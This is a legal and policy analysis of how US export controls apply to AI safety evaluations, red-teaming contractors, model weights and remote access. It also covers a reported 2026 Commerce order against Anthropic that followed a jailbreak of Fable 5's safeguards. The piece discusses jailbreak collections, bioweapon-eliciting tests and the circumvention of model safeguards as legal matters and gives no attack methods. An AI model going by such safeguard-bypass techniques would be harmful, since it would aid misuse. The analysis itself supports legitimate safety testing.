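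The department's proposal exempted the results of fundamental research from prior approval, but whether research counts as fundamental can depend on its subject. NNSA's *Best Management Practices for Releasing ITAR Technology into the Public Domain*, guidance from the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, says DDTC holds that research on high explosives is never fundamental. If DDTC took the same view of military biological agents, a university could not rely on the exclusion for them either.

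The Energy Department's Part 810 rules on civilian nuclear technology have their own exclusions for public information and fundamental research, but these do not cover proprietary research.

### A university benchmark

Suppose a group at an American university writes a biology benchmark, a set of questions with correct answers for scoring AI models, and some of the answers contain controlled production technology. The group has no sponsor and will post everything. The dataset is exempt from the EAR from the start, because section 734.8 covers it as research and section 734.7 lets the group circulate it to co-authors before release, so a Chinese student can help write it. Under the ITAR, the group can claim the exemption for fundamental research at an accredited university, but a partner in London cannot claim it for its own share of the work.

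Benchmark authors often keep some questions private so that developers cannot train models on them, rather than to protect trade secrets or security. BIS still treats technology that its authors do not intend to publish as subject to the EAR, "regardless of the source of the decision", so the private questions can need a license when the public ones do not. A download page that anyone can use is publication, but a page where the authors vet each applicant, or forbid users to pass the data on, probably is not.

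An AI company might offer the same group an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement. The exclusion would still apply if the company could only remove its own proprietary information, such as details of how it trained the model, but not if it could block publication of the test results. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies* cautions staff about signing confidentiality agreements related to research and about letting a sponsor approve publications in advance. The ITAR are at least as strict, since university research no longer counts as fundamental if the researchers accept "other restrictions on publication".

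The company may have a good reason to want a veto, because the paper could show people how to get harmful answers from a model already in use. But the permitted sponsor reviews cover patents and proprietary information, not public safety. A fixed embargo that gives the company time to fix its safeguards is therefore a better choice for the group than a veto, though BIS has not said how long an embargo can last.

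### A company's private results

A company that tests its model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and keeps the results confidential cannot use either EAR exclusion for those results. If it later publishes a summary, the exclusion for published information covers the summary but not the unpublished transcripts behind it.

Company researchers who intend to publish can sometimes discuss unpublished results with foreign colleagues without a license under the EAR. BIS gives the example of a corporate scientist who works on high-powered lasers and wants to discuss unpublished results with a colleague from Vietnam. The scientist may need a license while the company can still withhold the results. Once the company has cleared them and the scientist intends to publish, the same conversation is outside the EAR. An AI company could therefore clear a paper on its biological tests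 early and let foreign colleagues discuss it before it appears, as long as they discuss only what the company has cleared. This would not work for ITAR technical data, because a company is not an institution of higher learning.

### Answers that a model composes

A model may combine facts taken only from public papers into an answer that no paper contains. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that such combinations can be new controlled information, and Just Security gives this as one reason the exclusions will not cover every output.

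How much new information a model provides varies by answer. A model that repeats three published steps in textbook order adds nothing, but if it also works out an unpublished condition that makes the steps compatible, that condition is new and may meet the "required" test. BIS reasons similarly about an aircraft switch that a company modifies for military use. The technology common to both versions keeps its old classification, and only the technology specific to the modification takes the military one. A reviewer could likewise separate the published parts of an answer from what the model added, but would need to know the literature well.

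Some would argue that any reply from a public chatbot is already published, since anyone can ask for it. The EAR gives this argument some support. Section 734.7 has a non-exhaustive list of ways to publish, which includes subscriptions open to anyone and public dissemination in any form. A library book is published even if nobody has borrowed it. BIS has also said that whatever visitors learn by looking around on a factory tour, including controlled technology, "may be 'published'" if the tour is truly open to everyone, including competitors, and any fee is reasonable.

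Just Security takes the opposite view, that a reply is individual content for one recipient, while publication requires distribution to an unlimited audience. The library comparison also has a weakness. The book exists before the reader asks for it, but the answer does not, and another user who asks the same question may get a different answer. The factory comparison depends on the tour being open to everyone, and a service that excludes competitors or whole countries would not meet that condition.

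The second view seems stronger for an answer that only one user has seen, and the first has more force for an answer that the model gives reliably to anyone who asks. If the user posts the answer on a public website, it is published under the EAR anyway, unless it falls under the encryption or firearms exceptions. Under the ITAR's closed list, the argument from public access is weak in every case. It also does little for most safety testing before release, because the public cannot query an unreleased model or one with its safeguards switched off. (Whether a publicly offered model is itself published is a different question.)

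### Papers held back for safety

Researchers often leave their most dangerous findings out of a paper, as safety practice often recommends. According to BIS's answers, if an investigator withholds methods or outcomes "because of security concerns", those parts become subject to the EAR, while the rest of the paper remains exempt. Conversations with foreign colleagues before the decision to withhold do not become violations, but later ones may need a license.

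Suppose the missing paragraph explains an unpublished step in producing ricin. The author can send it to a Canadian co-author without a license while she still plans to publish it, but she needs a license once she decides to withhold it. If she had published it, both the co-author and anyone planning an attack could have read it in the journal.

The rule has some justification, since controls can keep a recipe from spreading only if it has not been published. The author has also judged the withheld passage too dangerous for general circulation, so it is not surprising that the government limits where she may send it. But the rule limits sharing with trusted colleagues too, including foreign specialists who could tell her whether the danger is real or help fix a model's safeguards. In biology, it mainly affects work with ricin and saxitoxin, and colleagues from outside the Australia Group.

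Few biologists would publish a recipe just to spare a co-author a license application. The incentive to publish is more likely to affect smaller decisions, such as whether to keep part of a benchmark private or to vet the people who download it. Groups that take these precautions take on licensing work that less careful groups avoid. The ITAR create less of this incentive because the State Department considers releasing technical data without approval to be a violation in itself.

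Authors who are unsure can voluntarily submit their work for US government review before publication. Under section 734.8, research that they then release in line with the review counts as intended for publication. In BIS's example of government-funded anthrax research, however, any material the reviewers restrict becomes subject to the EAR, just as it would if the authors had withheld it.

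## When testing a model could count as helping a weapons program

An American who tests a model alone in Ohio releases nothing to a foreign person, so the deemed-export rule does not apply. But US export law also restricts conduct, and some of these restrictions can apply even if nobody shares controlled information. The EAR limit the support that US persons may give to weapons and military-intelligence work (section 744.6) and restrict exporting anything for use in chemical or biological weapons (section 744.4). The ITAR control "defense services" to foreign persons (section 120.32).

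### Support by US persons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted Americans' weapons-related activities in 1991. A 1994 executive order directed it to continue, according to its proposed rule *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024). The aim was to stop Americans from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, even when they handled no goods subject to US export controls.

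As of August 2026, the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* requires a US person to have a BIS license to support any of the following.

| Activity | Where the limit applies | When BIS refuses a license |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosive devices | All countries except those on a published list | If the support would make a material contribution |
| Missiles | Country Groups D:4 and E:2 | If the support would make a material contribution |
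| Chemical or biological weapons | Worldwide | If the support would make a material contribution |
| Whole plants for listed chemical-weapons precursors | Outside the Australia Group | If the support would make a material contribution |
| Military-intelligence end uses and end users | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, and Country Groups E:1 and E:2 | Presumption of denial |

The list omits radiological weapons and cyberattacks, so a cyber evaluation is most likely to come under section 744.6 through the military-intelligence entry. No license exceptions apply to the four weapons entries.

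According to CSET, a Georgetown research group, "US person" here includes American companies, their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States, whatever their immigration status. A Canadian researcher in San Francisco is therefore a US person when she runs a test herself, even though she is a foreign person when a colleague shows her a controlled transcript. An American evaluator who moves to London remains a US person.

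"Support" includes shipping foreign goods to a weapons program and facilitating such shipments. It also includes performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" one of the listed activities, which is the important part for testers. A salaried red-teamer's work is employment, and an outside firm's is a contract. The regulation's examples are mostly commercial, such as buying, storing, financing and freight forwarding, but they also include "using", and the list is not exhaustive.

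### Exports for chemical and biological weapons

Section 744.4, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, requires a license for any item subject to the EAR, including technology, if the exporter knows that someone will use it to design, produce or stockpile chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. The item does not have to be on the control list. For example, an unpublished laboratory protocol that normally needs no license for export to Britain needs one if the sender knows that the recipient will use it for such a weapon. No license exceptions apply.

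BIS reviews applications case by case. It considers the specific end use, how much the export would contribute to a weapon, the destination country's record on nonproliferation, and any assurances against misuse.

Section 744.4 does not cover published information, which is not subject to the EAR, or a test whose results never leave the tester's hands.

BIS can also extend either rule by notice. Under section 744.6, it may tell a US person that an activity requires a license because it "could involve" prohibited support. BIS used this power in October 2022 to restrict Americans' work on advanced chip production in China, and could also use it to require licenses for particular testing activities. The underlying prohibition applies even if BIS has not given notice.

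### What a person has to know

Both EAR rules depend on what a person knows, and BIS counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. Section 744.4 applies when the person knows that the item *will* be used in a weapon, while section 744.6 applies when they know that the work *may* assist or benefit one.

Suppose a contractor sends a client an unpublished testing protocol and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance the client wants it for a weapon. That is not a high probability of use, so section 744.4 probably does not apply. But the contractor knows the work may help a weapons program, which is arguably enough for section 744.6. The word "may" must have some limit, or every microbiology teacher would need a license, but the regulation does not set one.

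The knowledge condition also protects testers from strict liability, because a tester who had no reason to suspect a client has not "supported" a weapons program in the relevant sense.

If an evaluation shows that a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and the company releases the model unchanged, the company will find it harder to deny knowing that its service may assist such work. Avoiding the test would also be risky, because willful avoidance is evidence of knowledge.

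### Defense services

The eCFR's *Defense service*, as of June 2026, defines the term in three parts:

- assistance to foreign persons, including training, in activities such as designing, producing, testing, repairing or using defense articles;
- furnishing controlled technical data to foreign persons;
- military training of foreign units and forces, including informal instruction and military advice.

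Advice about a weapon can need DDTC's approval even if no one shares a controlled document, because the definition lists assistance separately from technical data. CSET adds that the ITAR apply if an American uses an uncontrolled AI system to help a foreign person develop a better weapon.

Whether an evaluation counts as helping a weapons program usually depends on whether the help concerns an item on the Munitions List, such as a military biological agent. The ability to answer questions about weapons does not by itself make an AI model a defense article.

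### A US citizen prompts a model about pathogens

Bloomfield and colleagues describe an American on an AI safety team who gets a model to set out steps for genetically modifying pathogens for weapons. If no one else sees the answer, there is no foreign recipient, so there is no defense service. The tester also has not exported anything, so section 744.4 does not apply, and only section 744.6 is left to consider.

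Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the test should be lawful. They hold that testing a system to evaluate it is fundamentally different from developing a weapon, and that good-faith efforts to prevent misuse should not count as assisting or benefiting weapons production.

They state this briefly, but the regulation gives them more support than they mention. It prohibits support only for listed activities, such as designing biological weapons "in or by any country". In an ordinary test nobody is making a weapon, so the model's answer doesn't assist a weapons program. The company wants the answer so that it can stop the model from giving it to users. The rule's original purpose also supports their argument, since better safeguards make weapons less likely to spread.

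A cautious lawyer could read the same words differently. The rule covers "design" and "development", and the EAR count design research as development, so a workable plan for a weapon might be a design, whoever wrote it. The rule depends on what the tester knew and has no exception for good motives. It exempts US government employees and their support contractors from the military-intelligence entry, but not from the entry on biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who elicit such a plan might fear prison for having "assisted" in a weapon's "design".

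The good-faith reading seems better for an ordinary test. On the cautious reading, a vaccine developer who studied how an enemy might alter a virus would also need a license, with no exception available. A prison sentence requires a willful violation, which would be hard to prove against someone who tests openly to prevent misuse. But the case for the good-faith reading weakens as the test comes closer to producing something usable. If a tester corrects the model's mistakes until the plan works, and then leaves the plan on a widely shared drive, a weapon maker could benefit despite the tester's intentions.

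CSET's list of activities that the EAR and ITAR do not or could not cover includes those that happen entirely within the United States and involve no foreign persons. The tester in Ohio would then fall outside both sets of regulations. But this is hard to reconcile with section 744.6, which covers biological weapons in "any country or destination worldwide". Bloomfield and colleagues take that phrase to include the United States.

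Sources disagree on whether working only from published papers keeps a researcher outside the US-person controls. CSET wrote in 2023 that the controls apply even to published, open-source or fundamental research, because they regulate the person's activity rather than the information. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in its 2024 proposal, described a "longstanding policy" that the controls do not cover activities relating to published information or fundamental research, and proposed adding that policy to the definition of support.

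The August 2026 text does not contain the proposed wording. Its only express exclusion for published information and fundamental research applies to the rules on advanced chips, so someone could argue that the weapons entries have none. BIS's account of its own policy deserves more weight than CSET's, although an explanation in a proposed rule is not a regulation. The policy would help a university group working from open papers more than a company whose model and transcripts are confidential.

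### An American trains a foreign government's evaluators

Suppose an American tester spends a week in London teaching civilian staff at Britain's AI Security Institute how to measure biological risks. She is training foreign persons, but this part of the ITAR definition applies only if the training concerns defense articles. Lessons on writing questions, scoring answers and estimating error do not concern defense articles, but a worked example on producing a military agent probably does, and it may also disclose technical data.

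She might leave her slides and exercises with the institute so that it can train new staff. The Department of State (2024) explained in a proposed rule that training includes direct instruction as well as helping foreign persons develop their own training or giving them the means to run it. The department called this a clarification of an existing control, so the exercises need the same review as the lessons.

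If her students are soldiers, the definition's part on military training may also apply. That part does not mention defense articles, so a course that helps an army unit choose AI models for planning operations could need approval even if it never discusses a particular weapon. A civilian institute is not a foreign force, but a class that includes serving officers is harder to classify.

The 2024 proposal would also have controlled some intelligence-related assistance to foreign governments, even if the assistance had no link to a defense article. That could matter to a safety institute that works closely with its country's intelligence agencies. The ITAR definition still had its old wording in June 2026.

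Under the EAR, the London course raises little difficulty. The tester has no reason to think that British civil servants will help anyone make a biological weapon, and the military-intelligence entry does not cover Britain. Training evaluators in China could be very different. If their institute is a military-intelligence end user, any service that she knows may benefit it needs a license, including a lesson on statistics, and BIS presumes that it will refuse. (The government also cited the military-intelligence controls against Anthropic in June 2026.)

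In December 2022, Congress extended BIS's authority to cover work for foreign "military, security, or intelligence services". BIS proposed in 2024 to use this authority to restrict support for a broader set of military and intelligence bodies. The August 2026 text of section 744.6 does not include that expansion. If BIS adopts it, a tester will have to check more of her foreign government clients.

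### A contractor shares attack methods with a foreign client

Red-teaming contractors often collect techniques for getting past models' safeguards. If a contractor sells its collection to a foreign developer that wants to fix its models, the contractor ordinarily has no reason to expect the techniques to be used for weapons.

The position changes if the client has no model of its own, wants only techniques that unlock answers about pathogens, and refuses to explain why. CSET says BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance effectively requires an exporter to resolve such warning signs before going ahead. A contractor who deliberately does not ask may be treated as knowing the answer. Section 744.4 could then apply to the export of the unpublished techniques, and section 744.6 to the contractor's service, even if the techniques contain no biological information.

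The ITAR definition of a defense service includes assistance with testing a defense article. A contractor who red-teams the AI in a foreign army's missile is therefore likely to be furnishing a defense service, even if the only aim is to find safety faults. Sharing a way around a chatbot's safeguards is not ordinarily assistance with a defense article.

The same is true of methods for attacking military systems. In its 2024 proposal, the Department of State said that the definition already includes cyber services that disable or degrade defense articles without destroying them, and it proposed adding those words to make this explicit. On that view, a contractor who shows a client how to disable a military drone's navigation may need approval even if the contractor has never seen the drone's technical data.

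If the ITAR require a license for an activity, section 744.6 does not require a second one from BIS. The contractor should therefore settle the ITAR question first.

### Guidance on good-faith testing

As of early December 2026, BIS appears to have issued no guidance on whether good-faith testing falls outside section 744.6. A year earlier, Bloomfield and colleagues had proposed a written safe harbor and asked BIS to confirm explicitly that genuine biosecurity evaluations need no license under the US-person controls. The August 2026 text of section 744.6 does not mention AI evaluations. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips amends the same part of the EAR, but its summary does not mention safety testing either.

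Early clarification may be unlikely. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describes a Commerce Department that is emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry.

A laboratory that wants an official answer can apply for a license or request an advisory opinion, the route suggested in section 744.6 for companies unsure about particular chip factories. The standard for refusing a license under the weapons entries is narrower than the prohibition, because the support must make a "material contribution" to a weapon. A well-contained test should not do that, but the laboratory would still have to wait for the decision.

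## Whether model weights and access to a model can be controlled

The rules described so far apply to what testers learn from a model and whom they help with it. The government can also try to control the model itself, as the Commerce Department did in its June 2026 order to Anthropic.

An export control can apply to a model's weights, to particular outputs, or to use of the running model. The weights are the learned numbers in the model, and anyone who holds them can run a copy. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the weights the clearest fit for export law. Control of outputs depends on whether an answer contains controlled technology. In ordinary use, the weights stay on the company's servers, and a customer only sends prompts and reads replies. The difference between weights and use matters for safety work because an outside red-teamer usually only queries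 the model, while an engineer who repairs its safeguards may need the weights.

### The 2025 entry for model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added model weights to the Commerce Control List under a new entry, 4E091. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, applied the entry to models trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations. The count included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not data collection.

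Under the rule's counting method, training a simple model with N parameters on D examples takes 6ND operations, because each example takes about 2N operations to process and another 4N to work out how the parameters should change. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore reach the threshold of 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion examples. If more than 10 percent of the operations used unpublished data that a single other model had generated, the developer also had to count the operations spent generating the data. If that other model's weights were unpublished, the developer had to count its training too. These requirements made it harder to stay under the threshold by having one model teach another.

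The entry covered only closed models. It exempted weights published in the sense of section 734.7 and most weights derived from them. It also exempted a closed model if its training took fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. As open models improved, the entry would have covered fewer closed ones.

Exporting controlled weights required a license for every destination. By default, BIS would refuse licenses for users headquartered outside the United States and 18 partners, among them Britain, Canada, Japan and Taiwan. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the rule's text, includes an exception to the license requirement called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). Under AIA, a company headquartered in one of the partner countries could receive weights without a license if it was located outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries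 and stored them in a facility that met certain standards. The standards covered physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting, and limited how fast data could leave any interface through which someone might extract the weights.

The license requirement did not apply to deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country, whatever the employee's nationality. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of an American laboratory could have worked with its weights without a license, but a visiting tester might not have qualified for the exemption.

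BIS deliberately placed no new restrictions on remote use in the rule. It wrote that people abroad could continue to use even the most advanced models through apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software send prompts to a model.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The control on weights therefore never operated. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 19, 2026, though commentators often treat it as rescinded from the May 2025 announcement.

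### What remains for weights

The formal rescission came in the rule on remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule deletes entry 4E091. BIS kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule, neither of which controls weights: an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on certain foreign-made chips.

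The Commerce Control List therefore no longer has an entry specifically for model weights, but closed weights can still be subject to the EAR. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. Closed weights that match no other entry are presumably EAR99, the designation for unlisted items, so an American company could send them to a British evaluator without a license in most cases. It would still need a license under section 744.4 if it knew that the recipient would use them to design a biological weapon. A model built specifically to generate intrusion software might fall under the cyber entry 4D004.

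Removing the entry also reopened the question of whether the deemed-export rule covers sharing weights with foreign staff in the United States. The "E" in 4E091 put weights in the technology group, so showing them to a foreign colleague in California was a release of technology. Without the entry, a laboratory could argue that weights are closer to object code, because a machine runs them and no person can read them. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code. The argument is untested, and it would not help with sending weights abroad, which is an export whether they are technology or software.

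Open weights are much less likely to require an export license, because they are published. A developer that keeps a dangerous model closed remains subject to controls that it could escape by publishing the weights, as do researchers who withhold papers for safety. The practical reason for treating published weights differently is that a license requirement cannot undo the release of a file that anyone can download.

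### Remote use and the cloud opinions

BIS has long treated using software remotely differently from transferring it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions on cloud services, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Under these opinions, using software on someone else's server is not an export if no technology or source code passes to the user. Companies have relied widely on the opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

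By this reasoning, an evaluator in London who queries an American model through an API receives replies but not the model, so the company exports nothing unless a reply contains something controlled. The opinions predate today's language models, which answer any question a user types, while cloud programs usually do something narrower. BIS could decide that this difference justifies a new position, but companies have relied on the old one for more than a decade and could reasonably expect BIS to explain the change.

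A bill called the Remote Access Security Act would give BIS express power over remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Both Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. The bill is fair but not conclusive evidence of that, because legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt, and a vote by one chamber in 2026 shows little about what Congress meant when it passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018.

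Even if the bill became law, remote use of a model would not automatically need a license. BIS would still have to decide which models and users to control.

### The November 2026 rule on chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces a rule on remote access to chips and servers, not to models, though its title sounds broader. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence".)

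The new section 744.24 requires a license to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data center that supplies a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That equals 2,500 chips at 4,800 units each, the level at which the main control on advanced chips begins. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers that share work as a single system count together toward the threshold.

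A data center that starts serving such customers after receiving the chips also needs a license. A data center that already served them has 90 days from November 19 to get a license if it wants to continue. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers. It will review license applications case by case.

This design largely avoids the dispute over remote use. The license requirement applies to exporting or transferring a chip, and remote use matters only as the chip's intended purpose. BIS does not need the Remote Access Security Act to regulate chips this way, although Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier data center arrangements contestable.

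The rule does not affect a foreign tester who queries a model on servers in the United States. It depends on where a customer's company is headquartered, so a Chinese citizen who works for a British evaluation firm does not trigger it. If a Chinese company ran an American model at very large scale in a data center in Malaysia, that use might count toward the threshold, because BIS is concerned about running advanced models as well as training them, and the rule covers computing power that a center supplies indirectly. A safety evaluation would rarely need that much computing power.

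### The order to Anthropic

BIS can also control a product without writing a general rule, by sending a company an is-informed letter that requires it to get a license for specified exports. The letter takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has fairly regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department does not publish the letters, and broader public restrictions often follow.

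Ten days before the Anthropic letter, the White House had chosen a voluntary approach. Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, invited developers of certain advanced models to give the government access before release for a review of up to 30 days, focused on cyber abilities and national security. The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to a law firm's account of these events (HSF Kramer, 2026).

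Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from wide release because of its hacking abilities. On June 9 it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against cybersecurity tasks. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

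On June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that "until further notice" Anthropic needed an individually validated license before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the Mythos or Fable models. The requirement covered deemed exports and applied "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

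The order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those working in the United States. The company described it as a ban on access by any "foreign national", but the letter's term was "foreign person", so the order did not require Anthropic to end access for engineers with green cards.

The order did not restrict American customers, but they also lost access because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at such short notice. Safety testing also stopped. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights could also shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

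Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter removed the license requirement for Mythos 5 for the organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. A set of American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure could then regain access to Mythos 5.

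The second letter came with conditions. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Lutnick also reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements".

A third letter, dated June 30, ended the controls. Lutnick based the decision on BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) confirms that the withdrawal covered exports, reexports, in-country transfers and deemed exports. The word "now" suggests that the department thought the risk had changed, but in the quoted passages it does not abandon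 the legal theory behind the order.

The table shows who needed Commerce Department permission after each letter.

| Model and user | June 12 | June 26 | June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, Anthropic's foreign employees | License | No license | No license |
| Mythos 5, foreign employees of listed organizations | License | No license | No license |
| Mythos 5, all other foreign persons | License | License | No license |
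| Fable 5, all foreign persons | License | License | No license |

The exemption in the second letter covered only Mythos 5, not Fable 5, the version with added safeguards. For four days, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could use the more dangerous model without a license but needed one to use the safer model. An exemption written for safety work would have to cover both, because engineers need the safeguarded version to test its safeguards.

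### The government's account and the company's

The government never published its technical evidence. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest account of its reasons, which Rozenshtein summarizes. According to Sacks, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had shown a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and the export control as a reluctant last resort.

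Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow jailbreak, which revealed a few minor software flaws. The government already knew of those flaws, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic called the government's response disproportionate and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases of frontier models.

The two accounts differ mainly on how much the jailbreak unlocked. If it gave users all of Mythos 5's abilities, Anthropic's main reason for thinking Fable 5 safe to release had failed, and the minor flaws in one demonstration would not show how serious the danger was. If other public models could produce the same results, removing Fable 5 protected very little. Testing several models under the same attack could have settled much of this. Four House members from both parties sought that kind of evidence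 in a June 18 letter, which asked whether other public models had the same ability and whether the department had tested them all against one standard. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) reproduces the letter.

Suspicion about motives made the dispute harder to judge. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow some military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. These events may explain why many people doubted the government's account, but they do not show whether the jailbreak was serious.

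### The military-intelligence ground

The letter relied on two legal provisions, one of which was section 744.22(b) of the EAR. That section lets BIS require a license for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick named that risk but did not give the facts behind it or specify a military-intelligence use.

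Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding some factual basis. Another argument for a broad control is that a ban limited to users in Russia would be easy to evade. A Russian intelligence service would be unlikely to open an account under its own name, and it could work through a company in a friendly country.

But the same argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost any useful product. The provision concerns specific exports and a list of countries, while the letter covered every foreign person, including the British government's evaluators. Mayer Brown calls this use of the provision unprecedented. The justification is especially weak for Anthropic's employees, whom the company could supervise. The department exempted them as a group two weeks later, so it is hard to see how all of them could have been an unacceptable risk on June 12. The provision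 would have supported a narrower order much better, perhaps one requiring Anthropic to screen new customers for links to the listed countries.

### The emerging-technology ground

The other provision was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR. This section allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power.

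The four House members asked whether the department had gone through the interagency and public-notice process that, in their reading, the Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was necessary, S&P Global (2026) reported in July.

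Kessler's position makes sense in an emergency, when waiting for public comment would delay an interim control too long. But if the department never has to complete the process, it could control almost any technology by calling it "emerging" in a private letter. The better reading is probably that an interim control may come before the process but cannot replace it indefinitely. The department withdrew this control after 18 days, before that question became pressing.

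Mayer Brown also objects that controlled technology must be necessary for some item, and the letter did not name one for the models. The department could perhaps have named the cyber-intrusion tools on its control list. That would have supported controlling answers that help build such tools, but not controlling a model used mostly to draft emails and fix spreadsheets.

### Whether using the model is an export

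Both grounds apply only if giving someone access to a model is an export, reexport or transfer. Under the cloud opinions, it is not. BIS also said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

The Harvard Law Review essay suggests the department might answer that access to a model amounts to release if enough queries can reproduce what the model does. This could happen through distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way.

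The essay replies with a comparison to object code. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, but the EAR still exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. The possibility of extracting something controlled is therefore not enough to make a release. This comparison works only inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. Distillation also produces an imitation of the model, not its weights, and takes far more queries than an ordinary user sends. The risk of distillation would more readily justify limiting the number of queries, or acting against accounts that appear to be copying the model, than banning one Canadian lawyer's questions.

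The order was therefore easiest to justify legally for employees who handled the weights directly and hardest to justify for customers, whose use it mainly targeted. It may have been partly valid for foreign engineers at Anthropic even if it was invalid for everyone else.

### The published-software argument

The Harvard Law Review essay also suggests that Anthropic had a plausible argument that section 744.22 could not apply to Fable 5. Anthropic had offered the model to hundreds of millions of people, and if that made it "published" under section 734.7, it was outside the EAR.

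The argument that public access counts as publication cannot apply to Mythos 5, which was available only to selected organizations. It is weak for Fable 5 because the public never received the software, so a customer who had only read the model's replies had no copy to pass on. The AI Diffusion Rule also weighs against the argument, since the rule's entry for closed weights would have covered hardly any commercial model if public access through apps and APIs had counted as publication.

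Still, the argument creates a problem for the department. Letting people use Fable 5 neither publishes nor exports it unless use transfers the model. If it does, Anthropic had been transferring the model to anyone who signed up, which looks much more like publication. The department would then have to rely on the terms of service, or on the fact that users could not pass the model on, to show that Fable 5 was unpublished. Anthropic's simpler argument, that it had exported nothing, was the better one.

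### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so the court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California. The company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. On June 23 it sued in the federal court in Washington, DC, asking the judge to vacate the order and calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

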